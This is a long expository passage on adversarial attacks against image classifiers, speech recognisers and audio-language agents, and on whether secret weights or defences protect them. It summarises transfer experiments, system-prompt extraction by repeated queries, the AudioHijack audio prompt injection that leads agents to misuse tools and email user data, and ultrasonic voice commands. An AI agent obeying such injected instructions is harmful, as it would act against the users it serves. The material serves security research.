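All these tests compare a better attack with a worse one. They don't show what a sensible attacker would do about a missing fact, which may be to guess it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies this with game theory. In its game, the only secret is whether the target model has any defence against adversarial examples.

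The attacker can't see the target or send it test queries, so they build the attack on a surrogate model, which can be either defended or undefended. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks on 92 undefended and 89 defended image classifiers, using 18 of them as surrogates and the rest as targets. They used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of small picture) and ImageNet (1,000 kinds of photograph). Attacks may transfer differently between speech recognisers.

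The next table gives the average percentage of images that the target got wrong. The attacker wants a high number and the defender a low one.

| Images | Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 31.3 | 32.3 |

In each column, the attacker does better with a surrogate that matches the target, so knowing the defender's choice looks useful. Fenaux and colleagues measure how useful it is by comparing two versions of the game.

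In the Nash version, both sides choose at the same time, so the attacker has to guess the defender's choice. The solution is an equilibrium, as in Park and Park's model, and either side may choose at random with fixed probabilities. In the Stackelberg version, the defender chooses first and can't randomise, and the attacker sees the choice before picking a surrogate. The attacker's extra success in the Stackelberg version is the value of keeping the defender's choice secret.

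Fenaux and colleagues solved the game separately for each attack. What follows is a calculation from their table of averages instead.

On CIFAR-10, defending the target lowers its error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The rate falls from 77.4% to 14.8% if the surrogate is undefended, and from 25.3% to 20.4% if it is defended. The defender should therefore always defend. An attacker who works this out will use a defended surrogate, giving an error rate of 20.4%. The attacker would make the same choice if the defence were announced, so keeping it secret gains the defender nothing.

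On ImageNet, the defender would like to be defended against an undefended surrogate (30.0 against 57.4) but undefended against a defended one (31.3 against 32.3). The attacker always wants to match. Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, so both have to randomise. Let q be the probability that the defender leaves the model undefended. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

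57.4q + 30.0(1 − q) = 31.3q + 32.3(1 − q)

This gives q = 2.3/28.4, or about 8%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate about 3.5% of the time. The error rate is then 57.4 × 0.081 + 30.0 × 0.919, or about 32.2%. A defender who disclosed the choice would do best to defend, with an error rate of 32.3%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.08 percentage points, or roughly four of the 5,000 images that Fenaux and colleagues tested.

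Even this small saving depends on which defended surrogates are averaged. The full version of the paper also lists averages for a moderately robust surrogate, and with those the saving drops below 0.02 points.

The paper's own figures are higher. Disclosure raised the error rate by an average of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 points on ImageNet. But these averages leave out the attacks for which disclosure made no difference, which were four of the nine on CIFAR-10 and three of the nine on ImageNet. Over all nine attacks, the averages are about 0.25 and 0.22 points.

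The figures still exceed those from the table of averages because attacks differ, and bluffing helps the defender against some of them. The largest effect was 1.04 points, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With a defended surrogate, that attack makes defended targets fail on about 25% of images and undefended ones on about 17%. A defender facing only AutoAttack therefore gains by secretly dropping the defence about 12% of the time. But a real attacker can choose the attack as well as the surrogate. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, the value of secrecy was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

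Hiding the defence brings only a tiny benefit, and only in some of these games, though the paper concludes that it is "a beneficial strategy for the defender". Secrecy helps much more against an attacker who guesses badly about the defence. Researchers have usually tested transfer attacks with undefended surrogates only, and an attacker who did the same would cause 14.8% errors on a defended CIFAR-10 model instead of 20.4%. Keeping such an attacker ignorant lowers the error rate by 5.6 points, but that benefit ends once the attacker reads the paper.

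### What the game leaves out

The game counts only errors under attack, although most people who use a classifier aren't attacking it. Defended models make more mistakes on ordinary images than undefended ones, with error rates of 12.3% against 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% against 24.2% on ImageNet. A company might reasonably leave a model undefended for that reason, and an attacker who knew this would find the company's choice harder to guess than it is in the game.

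The bigger omission is queries, which attackers can often send. Fenaux and colleagues exclude them because a provider can limit their number, but it wouldn't take many to reveal the secret in this game. Suppose an ImageNet provider follows the 8% rule by making one random choice and keeping it for a year. An attacker sends 50 altered images made with an undefended surrogate. If the target behaves like the average model in the table, about 29 of them should fool it when it is undefended and about 15 when it is defended. With a cutoff of 22, the attacker would identify the provider's choice about 97% of the time, assuming the tries are independent.

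The provider would then be worse off than if it had defended the model and said so. An attacker who learns the choice causes an error rate of 57.4% in the worst 8% of cases and 32.3% in the rest, for an average of 34.3%. The provider therefore risks losing about two percentage points to gain 0.08, which is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 4%.

The provider could avoid this by making a new random choice for each image. The attacker would then learn nothing about the next choice from earlier answers. The provider could also publish the 8% figure, because at that setting the attacker gets the same 32.2% with either surrogate. Only the individual random choices have to stay secret, and they are small, unpredictable and constantly replaced, as a key should be under Kerckhoffs's principle. The Stackelberg version makes disclosure look more harmful because it allows the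 defender only one fixed choice.

Most secrets in an AI system are larger than one bit. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use information theory to estimate how many queries it takes to extract them. Suppose the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, each reply reveals I bits about it on average, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of getting it wrong. The number of queries N then satisfies

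N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I

For a system prompt with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and an ε of 1%, the numerator is 989, so the attacker needs at least 989 queries if each reply reveals one bit, or 99 if each reveals ten. For a one-bit secret such as the one in the game, the numerator is slightly negative, so the formula sets no minimum and one revealing reply could be enough.

The formula also shows that a key is protected by how little each guess reveals, not by its size. A random 128-bit key has much less uncertainty than this system prompt, but a wrong guess rules out only that one key, so I is almost zero and N is enormous. A language model's reply, by contrast, can run to hundreds of words and may quote the secret outright.

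Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven language models, with attacks that tried to extract system prompts, jailbreak the model or recover text it had been trained to forget. When the attacks adapted to the replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's numerical scores for each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full written reasoning needed a few dozen. A maker who hides the scores and the reasoning can make an attack take ten or more times as many queries, which helps substantially if the server also counts queries and blocks accounts.

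A thousand queries may be too high an estimate for newer models, though. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the adaptive attacker extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds. It took longer to extract all of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a provider might gain more by mixing several defences and hiding which one is in use. They didn't test this, and one of their results counts against it. Defended surrogates worked well against defended targets even when their defences differed, and the surrogate's robustness made little difference. If an attacker doesn't need to match the target's defence, hiding it won't help much.

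The game also takes the quality of the defence as given, but secrecy can affect who improves it. In Park and Park's model, closed systems deter well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones. The two models are compatible because the game measures the value of a fact the attacker lacks today, while Park and Park's model deals with who finds the next flaw.

Park and Park also calculated how many hackers are enough to guarantee their result. If one in five is malicious, the number ranges from 6 to 4,303. The high figure applies when closed systems are hard to examine, skill matters a lot, and good hackers are nearly as motivated as bad ones. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower. If a specialised model attracts fewer hackers than the result requires, there would be less to outweigh the small gains from secrecy in Fenaux and colleagues' game.

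## Experiments on speech recognisers and voice agents with secret internals

Fenaux and colleagues measured how attacks transfer between image classifiers. Other researchers tested transfer between speech recognisers and found that attacks built on one almost never worked on another, so keeping the weights secret seemed to give strong protection. Developers then changed how they trained recognisers, and by 2022 much of that protection was gone.

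### Commands that phones understand and people don't

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues set out to make recordings that a device would obey but a bystander wouldn't understand. They did this both as a black-box attacker and as a white-box attacker.

The researchers' black-box target was the assistant Google Now, which they ran on a Samsung phone and an iPhone. They could play a sound and see how the phone transcribed it, but they couldn't see Google's model. They distorted three commands and played them from speakers about three metres away, over background noise such as the sounds of a shopping mall. Paid online workers listened to the commands and wrote down what they heard.

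| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | Listeners, normal | Listeners, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

Listeners understood the distorted version of "Call 911" better than the normal one. The researchers already knew what the recording said, so they couldn't judge how it would sound to a stranger. Without that command, the phones recognised 70% of the distorted recordings, while listeners understood only 24%. A real attacker could avoid the mistake by testing the recordings on more people first, so the overall figure of 41% probably overstates how useful Google's secrecy was.

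The white-box target was CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose internals anyone can read. Sphinx recognised the attack command in 82 of 100 plays. Human listeners understood such commands in 1 of 377 attempts, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. In a second test, the team put an attack command between two ordinary spoken phrases. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the rest apparently took it for noise.

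Hiding the internals didn't stop attackers from giving Google Now commands. At most, it made those commands easier for people to notice, and even that is uncertain because the tests on Google Now and Sphinx differed in more than the attacker's knowledge. Sphinx was a different recogniser, and its microphone stood half a metre from the speaker in a quiet room.

Knowing the internals also wasn't enough by itself. The team's first white-box attempt did no better than the black-box attack, and listeners stopped understanding the commands only after the researchers refined the method. Producing one command then took 32 hours of computing, although an attacker could reuse it as often as they liked.

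### Attacks that did not transfer

Google Now displayed its transcription of each sound, which helped attackers. Without such feedback, an attacker has to build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), tested whether attacks transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker.

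Researchers trained several copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, on the same recordings with the same settings. Some copies differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, while others shared the seed too. The researchers took 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and altered them so that a surrogate copy produced a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as "open the door". This gave them 17,243 altered recordings that worked on the surrogate, but none worked on any other copy. They repeated the experiment with a second attack method and 239,968 recordings, and again none transferred. The attacker's sentence did not appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcriptions.

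Copies trained with the same seed still differed because graphics chips don't do arithmetic in exactly the same way every time. These tiny differences grow over days of training and give the finished models different weak spots.

The nearly 240,000 failures all came from the same 98 original recordings and a handful of target sentences, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent tests would be. Attacks transferred only when the researchers chose much easier targets, which few attackers would want. When they aimed for the transcription that the recogniser already ranked second, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", the attack transferred 6.5% of the time with faint changes to the sound and 40% with louder ones. For the third-ranked transcription, the figures were 3% and 31%.

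Two years later, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, examined why attacks on one speech recogniser rarely work on another. They planned to change one part of DeepSpeech at a time and see when attacks began to transfer, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They attributed this to the size of the model and its training data, which would hide the effect of any single part.

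Researchers built a tiny speech recogniser that recognised only the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies in the same way, made 4,050 altered recordings, and tested each recording on the four copies it wasn't built for. An attack counted as a success if the copy being tested gave the number the attacker had chosen. The researchers then changed one part of the recogniser, retrained all five copies and repeated the test.

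| Version of the tiny recogniser | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Learns its own sound analysis instead of using a fixed formula | 60% |
| No recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| Knows 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Hears four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

Recurrent networks, which carry information from each slice of sound to the next, are harder to control with an attack built on a different model, perhaps because a mistake early in the recording affects everything after it. The original recogniser also assigned a letter to every slice before combining the letters into a word. An attack on it has to get nearly all the slices right, since a few wrong ones can turn "cat" into "hat". If a model instead gives the whole recording a single label, the attack only has to get that label right.

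The last row follows from multiplication. If each number in a sequence of four has a 42% chance of transferring, and the chances are independent, all four transfer with probability 0.42⁴, or about 3%, while Abdullah and colleagues measured 4%. By the same calculation, a sentence of 15 words, which they give as the average length in English, would transfer about twice in a million attempts. This estimate is rough because real recognisers are much more complicated than one that recognises nine numbers.

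These results suggest that secret weights protect a voice assistant's speech recogniser better than its check on the owner's voice. That check uses a speaker-recognition model, which decides who is talking and gives only one answer per recording. Abdullah and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already transferred attacks between such models, at least those that ignore which words the person says.

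They suggested combining the voice check with a speech recogniser, so that an attack would also have to get a particular phrase past the recogniser. They expected this to work because real recognisers need long outputs and large vocabularies, which had blocked attacks from transferring in the tiny recogniser. They concluded that real recognisers would probably stay safe from transferred attacks.

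### Exact weights as an accidental key

The attacker in the DeepSpeech experiments knew the design, the training recordings, the settings and in some cases even the seed, but not the exact weights. Every attempt to make another copy produce an unrelated command failed. This is close to what Kerckhoffs asked for, with the weights as the key, though nobody had designed them as one. They worked as a key because training happened to give each copy its own weak spots.

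The weights of a DeepSpeech model were a fairly good key in one respect, because they could be replaced. If they leaked, the maker could train a new copy from the same recipe, which took Abdullah and colleagues about two days. Their results suggest that attacks built on the leaked copy would then stop working. Retraining is slower than changing a password, but much faster than designing a new recogniser.

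It was a poor key in other respects because, like a hidden design, it was the same in every device that ran the model, and nobody could calculate how hard it was to guess. The failures in 2020 showed only that two attack methods didn't work, and someone could still find another that did.

The key also defended against only one type of attack. Carlini's team hadn't needed Google's weights, because their black-box attack relied on how recognisers process sound before it reaches the model, and many recognisers do this in similar ways. Abdullah and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that attacks on this early stage depend less on the particular model. As of the 2022 study, however, nobody had used one to make a recording that sounded normal to people but was transcribed as a sentence the attacker had chosen.

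### A dissenting review and attacks on commercial services

At about the same time, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in another review of the field, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They thought the failed attacks had fitted one copy of DeepSpeech too closely. They used the same basic method but made the altered recordings more resistant to noise. Five of the ten commands they tried transferred to Microsoft's commercial speech service, and three of those five also transferred to later versions of DeepSpeech.

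| Command | Worked on the surrogate | Also worked on the next DeepSpeech version | Also worked on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "How is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "Open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "Open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "Turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

Four of the five commands transferred better to another company's product than to the next version of the same program, which is hard to explain if transfer depends only on how similar two models are.

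The results are less impressive than they look. All the recordings for a command came from a single run of the attack on one two-second clip of a song, so 87 successes out of 92 is closer to one independent success than to 87. The added sound was also loud, with the original clip only about 2 to 16 times as powerful. And Chen and colleagues counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in Microsoft's top five transcriptions or DeepSpeech's top ten, whereas an assistant would normally act on the first.

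Still, loose counting can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah's team also checked the top ten transcriptions in 2020, tried louder changes, and found nothing. The dissenters seem to have been right that "almost never" was too strong. Their results fit the pattern from Google Now, where an attacker who didn't know the weights could succeed by making a more noticeable sound.

Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack by several of the same researchers, used a commercial service's answers to train a surrogate model. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, attacks built on this surrogate alone transferred poorly, partly because imitating a speech recogniser takes far more data than imitating an image classifier. The researchers got better results by adding a large open-source recogniser. Chen and colleagues used the project's code to make recordings of "open YouTube" and "navigate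 to my house" that fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services. The open-source recogniser helped even though neither company had published it.

Attackers who relied on queries alone did worse. Abdullah and colleagues (2022) wrote that such attacks had not succeeded against real-world recognisers. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tried one on seven recognisers that normally got 3% to 6% of words wrong. It raised their error rates by 7 to 20 percentage points. The extra errors could ruin a transcript, but they wouldn't let an attacker choose what it says.

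### What shared pretraining gives away

DeepSpeech learned only from transcribed recordings. By 2022, many developers trained recognisers in two stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns from thousands of hours of untranscribed speech by predicting stretches of sound that the developer has masked. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the recording itself supplies the right answer. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of transcribed recordings. Anyone can download a pretrained model and do only the second stage, which saves a lot of work.

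Olivier and Raj found the first sign that keeping a recogniser's internals secret protects it less when it is fine-tuned from a public model. They took two recognisers fine-tuned from the public model Wav2Vec2, one on 960 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 100 hours. An attack built on the first made the second produce about 52% of the words in the attacker's sentence. The reverse attack achieved 39%. Between recognisers without pretraining, the share was at most 14%.

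The team also built an attack meant only to cause mistakes, using the public model alone and neither fine-tuned version. Changes that people can barely hear raised one recogniser's word error rate from 6% to 29% and the other's from 4% to 49%. Louder changes raised the rates to 82% and 96%. The attack had much less effect on a larger, separately pretrained version of Wav2Vec2.

A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret may therefore be hiding very little, as Olivier and Raj warned. The company also loses the best feature of the accidental key, which was that the maker could replace it. If the weights leak and the company fine-tunes the same public model again, the new weights will be different, but many of the weak spots will probably be the same.

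*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) showed that two models can share weak spots even when they have no weights in common. Abdullah's earlier papers had found almost no transfer. The experiment used three pretrained recognisers as surrogates to alter 85 recordings, then tested the recordings on 12 other recognisers. The original speech was about 1,000 times as powerful as the added sound, so the changes were far fainter than those in the 2021 review.

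| Target recognisers | Number | Match with the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on the same collections of speech as the surrogates | 6 | 50% to 81% |
| Self-supervised pretraining on partly or wholly different speech | 2 | 20% to 22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6% to 8% |

The last column measures success by words rather than whole commands. A score of 50% means that the recogniser transcribed roughly half the words in the attacker's sentence, which might not be enough to make an assistant do anything. But an attacker who only wanted to spoil the transcript would have succeeded against almost all the recognisers. All eight with self-supervised pretraining had a word error rate of 100% or more, and the other four had rates between 63% and 91%.

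The 12 recognisers differed in many ways besides pretraining. To isolate its effect, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without it, this time counting matching characters. Between versions with separate pretraining and the same fine-tuning, about 25% to 47% of characters matched. When only one of the two models had pretraining, the match was below 12%. Two models without pretraining reached about 20%, which the researchers treat as borderline for partial success. Pretraining in both models was therefore necessary for an attack to transfer well, but not sufficient, because models with very little fine-tuning made poor surrogates.

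The researchers' explanation starts with how specific an attack on speech has to be. A vocabulary of 170,000 words allows about 10²⁶ sequences of five words, and the attacker wants just one. For the attack to transfer, the surrogate and the target have to react in the same way to many details of the sound. A less specific attack should therefore transfer more easily. When the researchers only tried to put the word "But" at the start of a transcript, the attack transferred 18% of the time between small recognisers without pretraining, compared with 0% for earlier attacks that aimed for a whole sentence.

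The researchers next consider what a model learns from transcribing speech and from predicting missing sound. Speech contains far more information than anyone needs to transcribe it, which is why people can follow a conversation over a bad phone line. A recogniser that only learns to transcribe can rely on some of the patterns in speech, and two such recognisers can rely on different patterns and be equally accurate. A model that has to predict missing sound needs as many of the patterns as it can find, so two models trained this way rely on many of the same ones.

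In terms of the toy wake-word detector, pretraining increases *a*, the share of weights on which the surrogate and the target agree. Olivier and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and didn't measure the overlap between models directly, but it fits their main result well. Success was highest when the surrogate and target had learned from the same speech, lower when they had learned from different speech, and lowest without self-supervised pretraining.

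This also explains why the number of secret weights is a misleading measure of protection. A large Wav2Vec2 model has about 300 million weights, but even if all of them are private, much of what an attacker needs to know comes from public recordings and a published training method. The attacker can repeat that training, or download a model from someone who already has, without needing the exact weights.

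Keeping a model secret can still protect it, because some attacks transfer poorly between models. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built an attack that disrupts live speech and tested whether it transferred. Recordings made using Wav2Vec2 as the surrogate raised that model's word error rate from 2% to 36%, and raised the rate for HuBERT, another model with self-supervised pretraining, to 19%. The error rate for Whisper-small, which was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%.

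Whisper also differs from the other two in how it analyses sound and produces text, so the experiment can't show which difference protected it. The result doesn't mean Whisper is safe, because its weights are public and an attacker could use Whisper itself as the surrogate. The result is more encouraging for a company whose secret recogniser doesn't resemble any public one.

Most of these experiments fed sound files directly into the recogniser. Attacks through a loudspeaker are harder, even for someone who has the weights. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) had full access to Wav2Vec2, played the attacks from a portable speaker and recorded them with a laptop. The best attack worked in 4 of 10 plays, took over 11 hours to compute, and still sounded noisy. Echoes and cheap loudspeakers therefore give a smart speaker in a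 living room some protection, whether or not its maker keeps the internals secret, but they don't protect an assistant that accepts uploaded recordings.

### AudioHijack and the agents with open relatives

The most recent large test of voice agents used uploaded recordings. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call AudioHijack. A user gives an assistant a recording, for example of a meeting, and asks for a transcript. An attacker, who can't see or change the user's request, has altered the recording beforehand to make the assistant do something the user never asked for. To a person, the alteration sounds like a slight echo.

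The team first attacked 13 open audio-language models with full knowledge of their weights. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing the user's request to misusing tools, and tested each attack on 100 requests that they hadn't used to prepare it. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of only 15% to 42% for attacks that didn't involve tools. It converts all sound into symbols from a set of just 1,000, which seems to leave an attacker little room for small adjustments.

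Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial agents, one hosted by Microsoft and two by Mistral, a French AI company. Microsoft's agent and Mistral's smaller one were closely related to open models, so the team could prepare the attacks on those. Mistral's larger agent shared an audio encoder (the component that converts sound into a form the language model can use) with the open model, but its language model was different and much bigger. The companies hadn't revealed the exact format in which each agent received its tool instructions.

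| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, close open relative | Mistral, close open relative | Mistral, same audio encoder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if it can't hear the recording | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuses the user's request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Gives false information | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gives a harmful link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Changes its persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuses a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
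| Average of the six | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Misusing a tool is the most serious of these. The hijacked agents ran searches the user hadn't asked for, downloaded files from a source the attacker controlled, and emailed the user's information to someone else. When the attackers had access to a closely related open model, this worked in 58% and 65% of the tests, even though they didn't know the agents' tool format. The team reported the problem to both companies.

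The team only sent recordings that had already worked on an open model, so the table shows how much protection was left. Of the tool attacks that worked on the open relative, 42% failed on Microsoft's agent and 35% failed on Mistral's smaller one. On the agent that shared only the audio encoder, 59% failed. The harmful link had the lowest success rate on that agent, at 0.14. This fits the earlier finding that more specific attacks are harder to transfer, since a web address is useless if one character is wrong.

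Even a success rate of 0.41 per recording does not leave much protection if an attacker can try more than once. If each recording succeeds or fails independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one of three different recordings works.

The exact rates are uncertain. The team chose 50 successful trials for each kind of misbehaviour, so chance alone could move a rate like 0.58 by about 14 points in either direction. Each trial also included a particular user request, which a real attacker can't choose. About 85% of tool attacks had worked on the open relatives. If the other 15% would also have failed on the commercial agents, the rates across all requests would be about 0.50 for Microsoft's agent and 0.56 for Mistral's.

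The secret in this test was also fairly small. Chen and colleagues gave the commercial agents the same tools and definitions as the open models, and the companies hid only the format around those definitions. Attacks that call a tool by name, at least, would be harder for an attacker who doesn't know which tools a company has connected. The team also tested simple agents through the companies' programming interfaces, not on phones or smart speakers, so the attacks didn't have to work on audio played through the air.

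A secret system prompt might also weaken an attack prepared on an open model. *AudioHijack* didn't test this separately, but *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) did for a cruder attack meant only to disrupt the model's answers. The researchers prepared the attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model, with the default prompt "You are a helpful assistant", then switched to a longer prompt that described a voice assistant and included an instruction to ignore background noise.

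On the paper's measure of disruption, where an undisturbed recording scores about 1, the attack scored 14 with the original prompt and 12 with the new one. Random noise scored about 3 with either prompt. Scores varied so much between recordings that the drop from 14 to 12 may be due to chance. Hiding the prompt apparently does little against this kind of attack, though an attack that has to trigger an exact tool command could be more sensitive to the prompt.

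### Agents with no open relative

Each of AudioHijack's three commercial targets was at least partly related to an openly published model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model whose weights the attacker can read, and that it transfers poorly between model families. The rates of 0.58 and 0.65 are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on an agent from a company that has published nothing similar.

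The other experiments give only indirect evidence about such an agent. Whisper-small's resistance to attacks built on another model family suggests that hidden weights could still help a great deal. That conclusion needs caution, because the older attacks on Google's and Microsoft's speech services used open recognisers that neither company had made. Researchers were still developing attacks on closed speech services in 2024. Xie's team cites ALIF, which targets commercial speech platforms, and Protopopov cites another that needs no queries to the target.

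Hiding a model's weights can't stop an attack that relies only on the model's ordinary ability to understand language. Chen and colleagues list an earlier example from 2024, a jailbreak aimed at GPT-4o in which the attacker says a carefully worded request aloud.

A company can partly control whether an open model similar to its agent exists. Publishing a smaller version lets outsiders look for flaws, which Park and Park's model supports, but it also gives attackers a surrogate. Results from Mistral's two agents suggest a compromise, which is to publish a model that has less in common with the commercial agent. Tool attacks prepared on the open model worked 65% of the time on the agent that closely resembled it, and 41% of the time on the one that shared only the audio encoder. Training a separate audio encoder for the commercial agent might lower the rate further. That encoder would probably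 have to learn from different speech as well, since the 2022 experiments showed that models can share weaknesses without sharing any weights.

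## Experiments on commands that people cannot hear or see

The attacks in the previous section altered a sound so that a model would misinterpret it. Other researchers sent ordinary spoken commands through unintended channels, such as ultrasound, laser light or vibrations in a tabletop. Owners and other people nearby had no easy way to notice these commands.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

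People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations a second), and a voice assistant has no use for them. Its filter is supposed to remove them before they reach the recogniser. But the sound goes through the microphone and the amplifier first, and both distort it slightly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the distortion with a squared term:

output = A × input + B × input²

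A perfect microphone would have only the first term. Engineers normally treat the effects of the second as unwanted distortion.

Suppose an attacker wants the device to register a 1 kHz tone, which is within the range of speech. The attacker plays a 25 kHz tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall 1,000 times a second, much as an AM radio station does. With t in milliseconds, the sound is

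input = (1 + cos 2πt) × cos 50πt

Multiplying this out gives three steady tones that nobody can hear, one at 25 kHz and two at 24 and 26 kHz that are half as strong. The squared term then multiplies the tones together, and multiplying two tones produces new tones at the difference and the sum of their frequencies.

| Tones multiplied | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 25 kHz | 1 kHz | 49 kHz |
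| 25 and 26 kHz | 1 kHz | 51 kHz |
| 24 and 26 kHz | 2 kHz | 50 kHz |

Squaring also multiplies each tone by itself, which gives a constant and further tones at 48, 50 and 52 kHz. The filter removes everything from 24 kHz upwards, including the three original tones. This much gets through:

B × (¾ + cos 2πt + ¼ cos 4πt)

The device has produced the 1 kHz tone itself, along with a 2 kHz tone a quarter as strong. The filter can't remove either, because both are within the frequency range of the human voice.

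Speech is a mixture of many tones, but the same calculation applies. If v is the voice signal, the part that gets through is (B/2) × (1 + 2v + v²). The 2v term is the command, and the v² term is distortion, like the 2 kHz tone in the example. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the speech was clear enough by recording the word "Hey" on a phone. On a standard measure of distortion, the version sent by ultrasound scored 7.6 and ordinary playback scored 3.1. Speech recognisers can usually handle scores below 8.

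### Ultrasound through the air

Zhang and colleagues tested ultrasonic commands on 16 models of phone, computer, smart speaker and car, with seven speech recognisers including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They pointed an ultrasonic loudspeaker at each device's most responsive microphone and counted a command as a success only if the whole transcript was correct. The commands worked on nearly every device. The one clear exception was an iPhone 6 Plus, which activated when the loudspeaker was 2 cm away but didn't recognise any commands.

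The commands worked only at short range, reaching an iPhone 4s from 175 cm and an Amazon Echo from 165 cm, but an Audi from only 10 cm and an iPhone 6s from 4 cm. Background noise also made recognition less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "Turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, achieved somewhat longer ranges of over 3 m for an Android phone and over 2 m for an Echo.

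Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner's voice, but it checked the voice only for the wake phrase. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it up. Once Siri had been activated by hand, it recognised a command to make a phone call in all 89 voices.

The squared term helps explain why the range was so short. In open air, sound pressure roughly halves when the distance doubles. Halving the ultrasound's pressure cuts the recovered command to a quarter, and air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech. An attacker can turn up the volume, but the loudspeaker distorts sound too, and at high power it starts to play the command audibly.

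Researchers got around this by using many loudspeakers at once. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) lists one system that reached 7.62 m with 61 loudspeakers and another that reached an iPhone X from 19.8 m with 40. Both needed bulky power supplies and signal generators, which would be hard to use unnoticed in a café. Earlier portable devices had a range of 3 m at most, and the portable version of the 2017 attack reached 27 cm.

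Ning and colleagues built a device that fits in a travel bag. It uses an acoustic metamaterial, a 3D-printed structure with details smaller than the wavelength of the sound passing through it. The structure blocks the audible leak and strengthens the ultrasound. From 8.85 m, the device succeeded 76% of the time on average across Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese assistants, XiaoAI and Xiaoyi.

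The attack sends each command five times. If the tries were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.24⁵). They probably aren't, because a phone whose microphone is less sensitive to ultrasound will be less sensitive on every try. Even so, the need for bulky equipment no longer protects owners as well as it did in 2017.

### Ultrasound through a table

Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table and sent ultrasonic commands to a phone lying on top. This worked on 15 of 17 phones from 30 cm away. The attacker doesn't need a clear path through the air. When the team blocked one phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, airborne ultrasound stopped working but the vibrations still got through.

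The attack's range depended heavily on the table's material. Commands worked along a thin aluminium strip 30 feet (about 9 m) long, the longest the team could buy. On fibreboard the limit was about 50 cm, and on a polyethylene tabletop the attack failed. According to SciTechDaily, one of the researchers said that a tablecloth would protect a phone.

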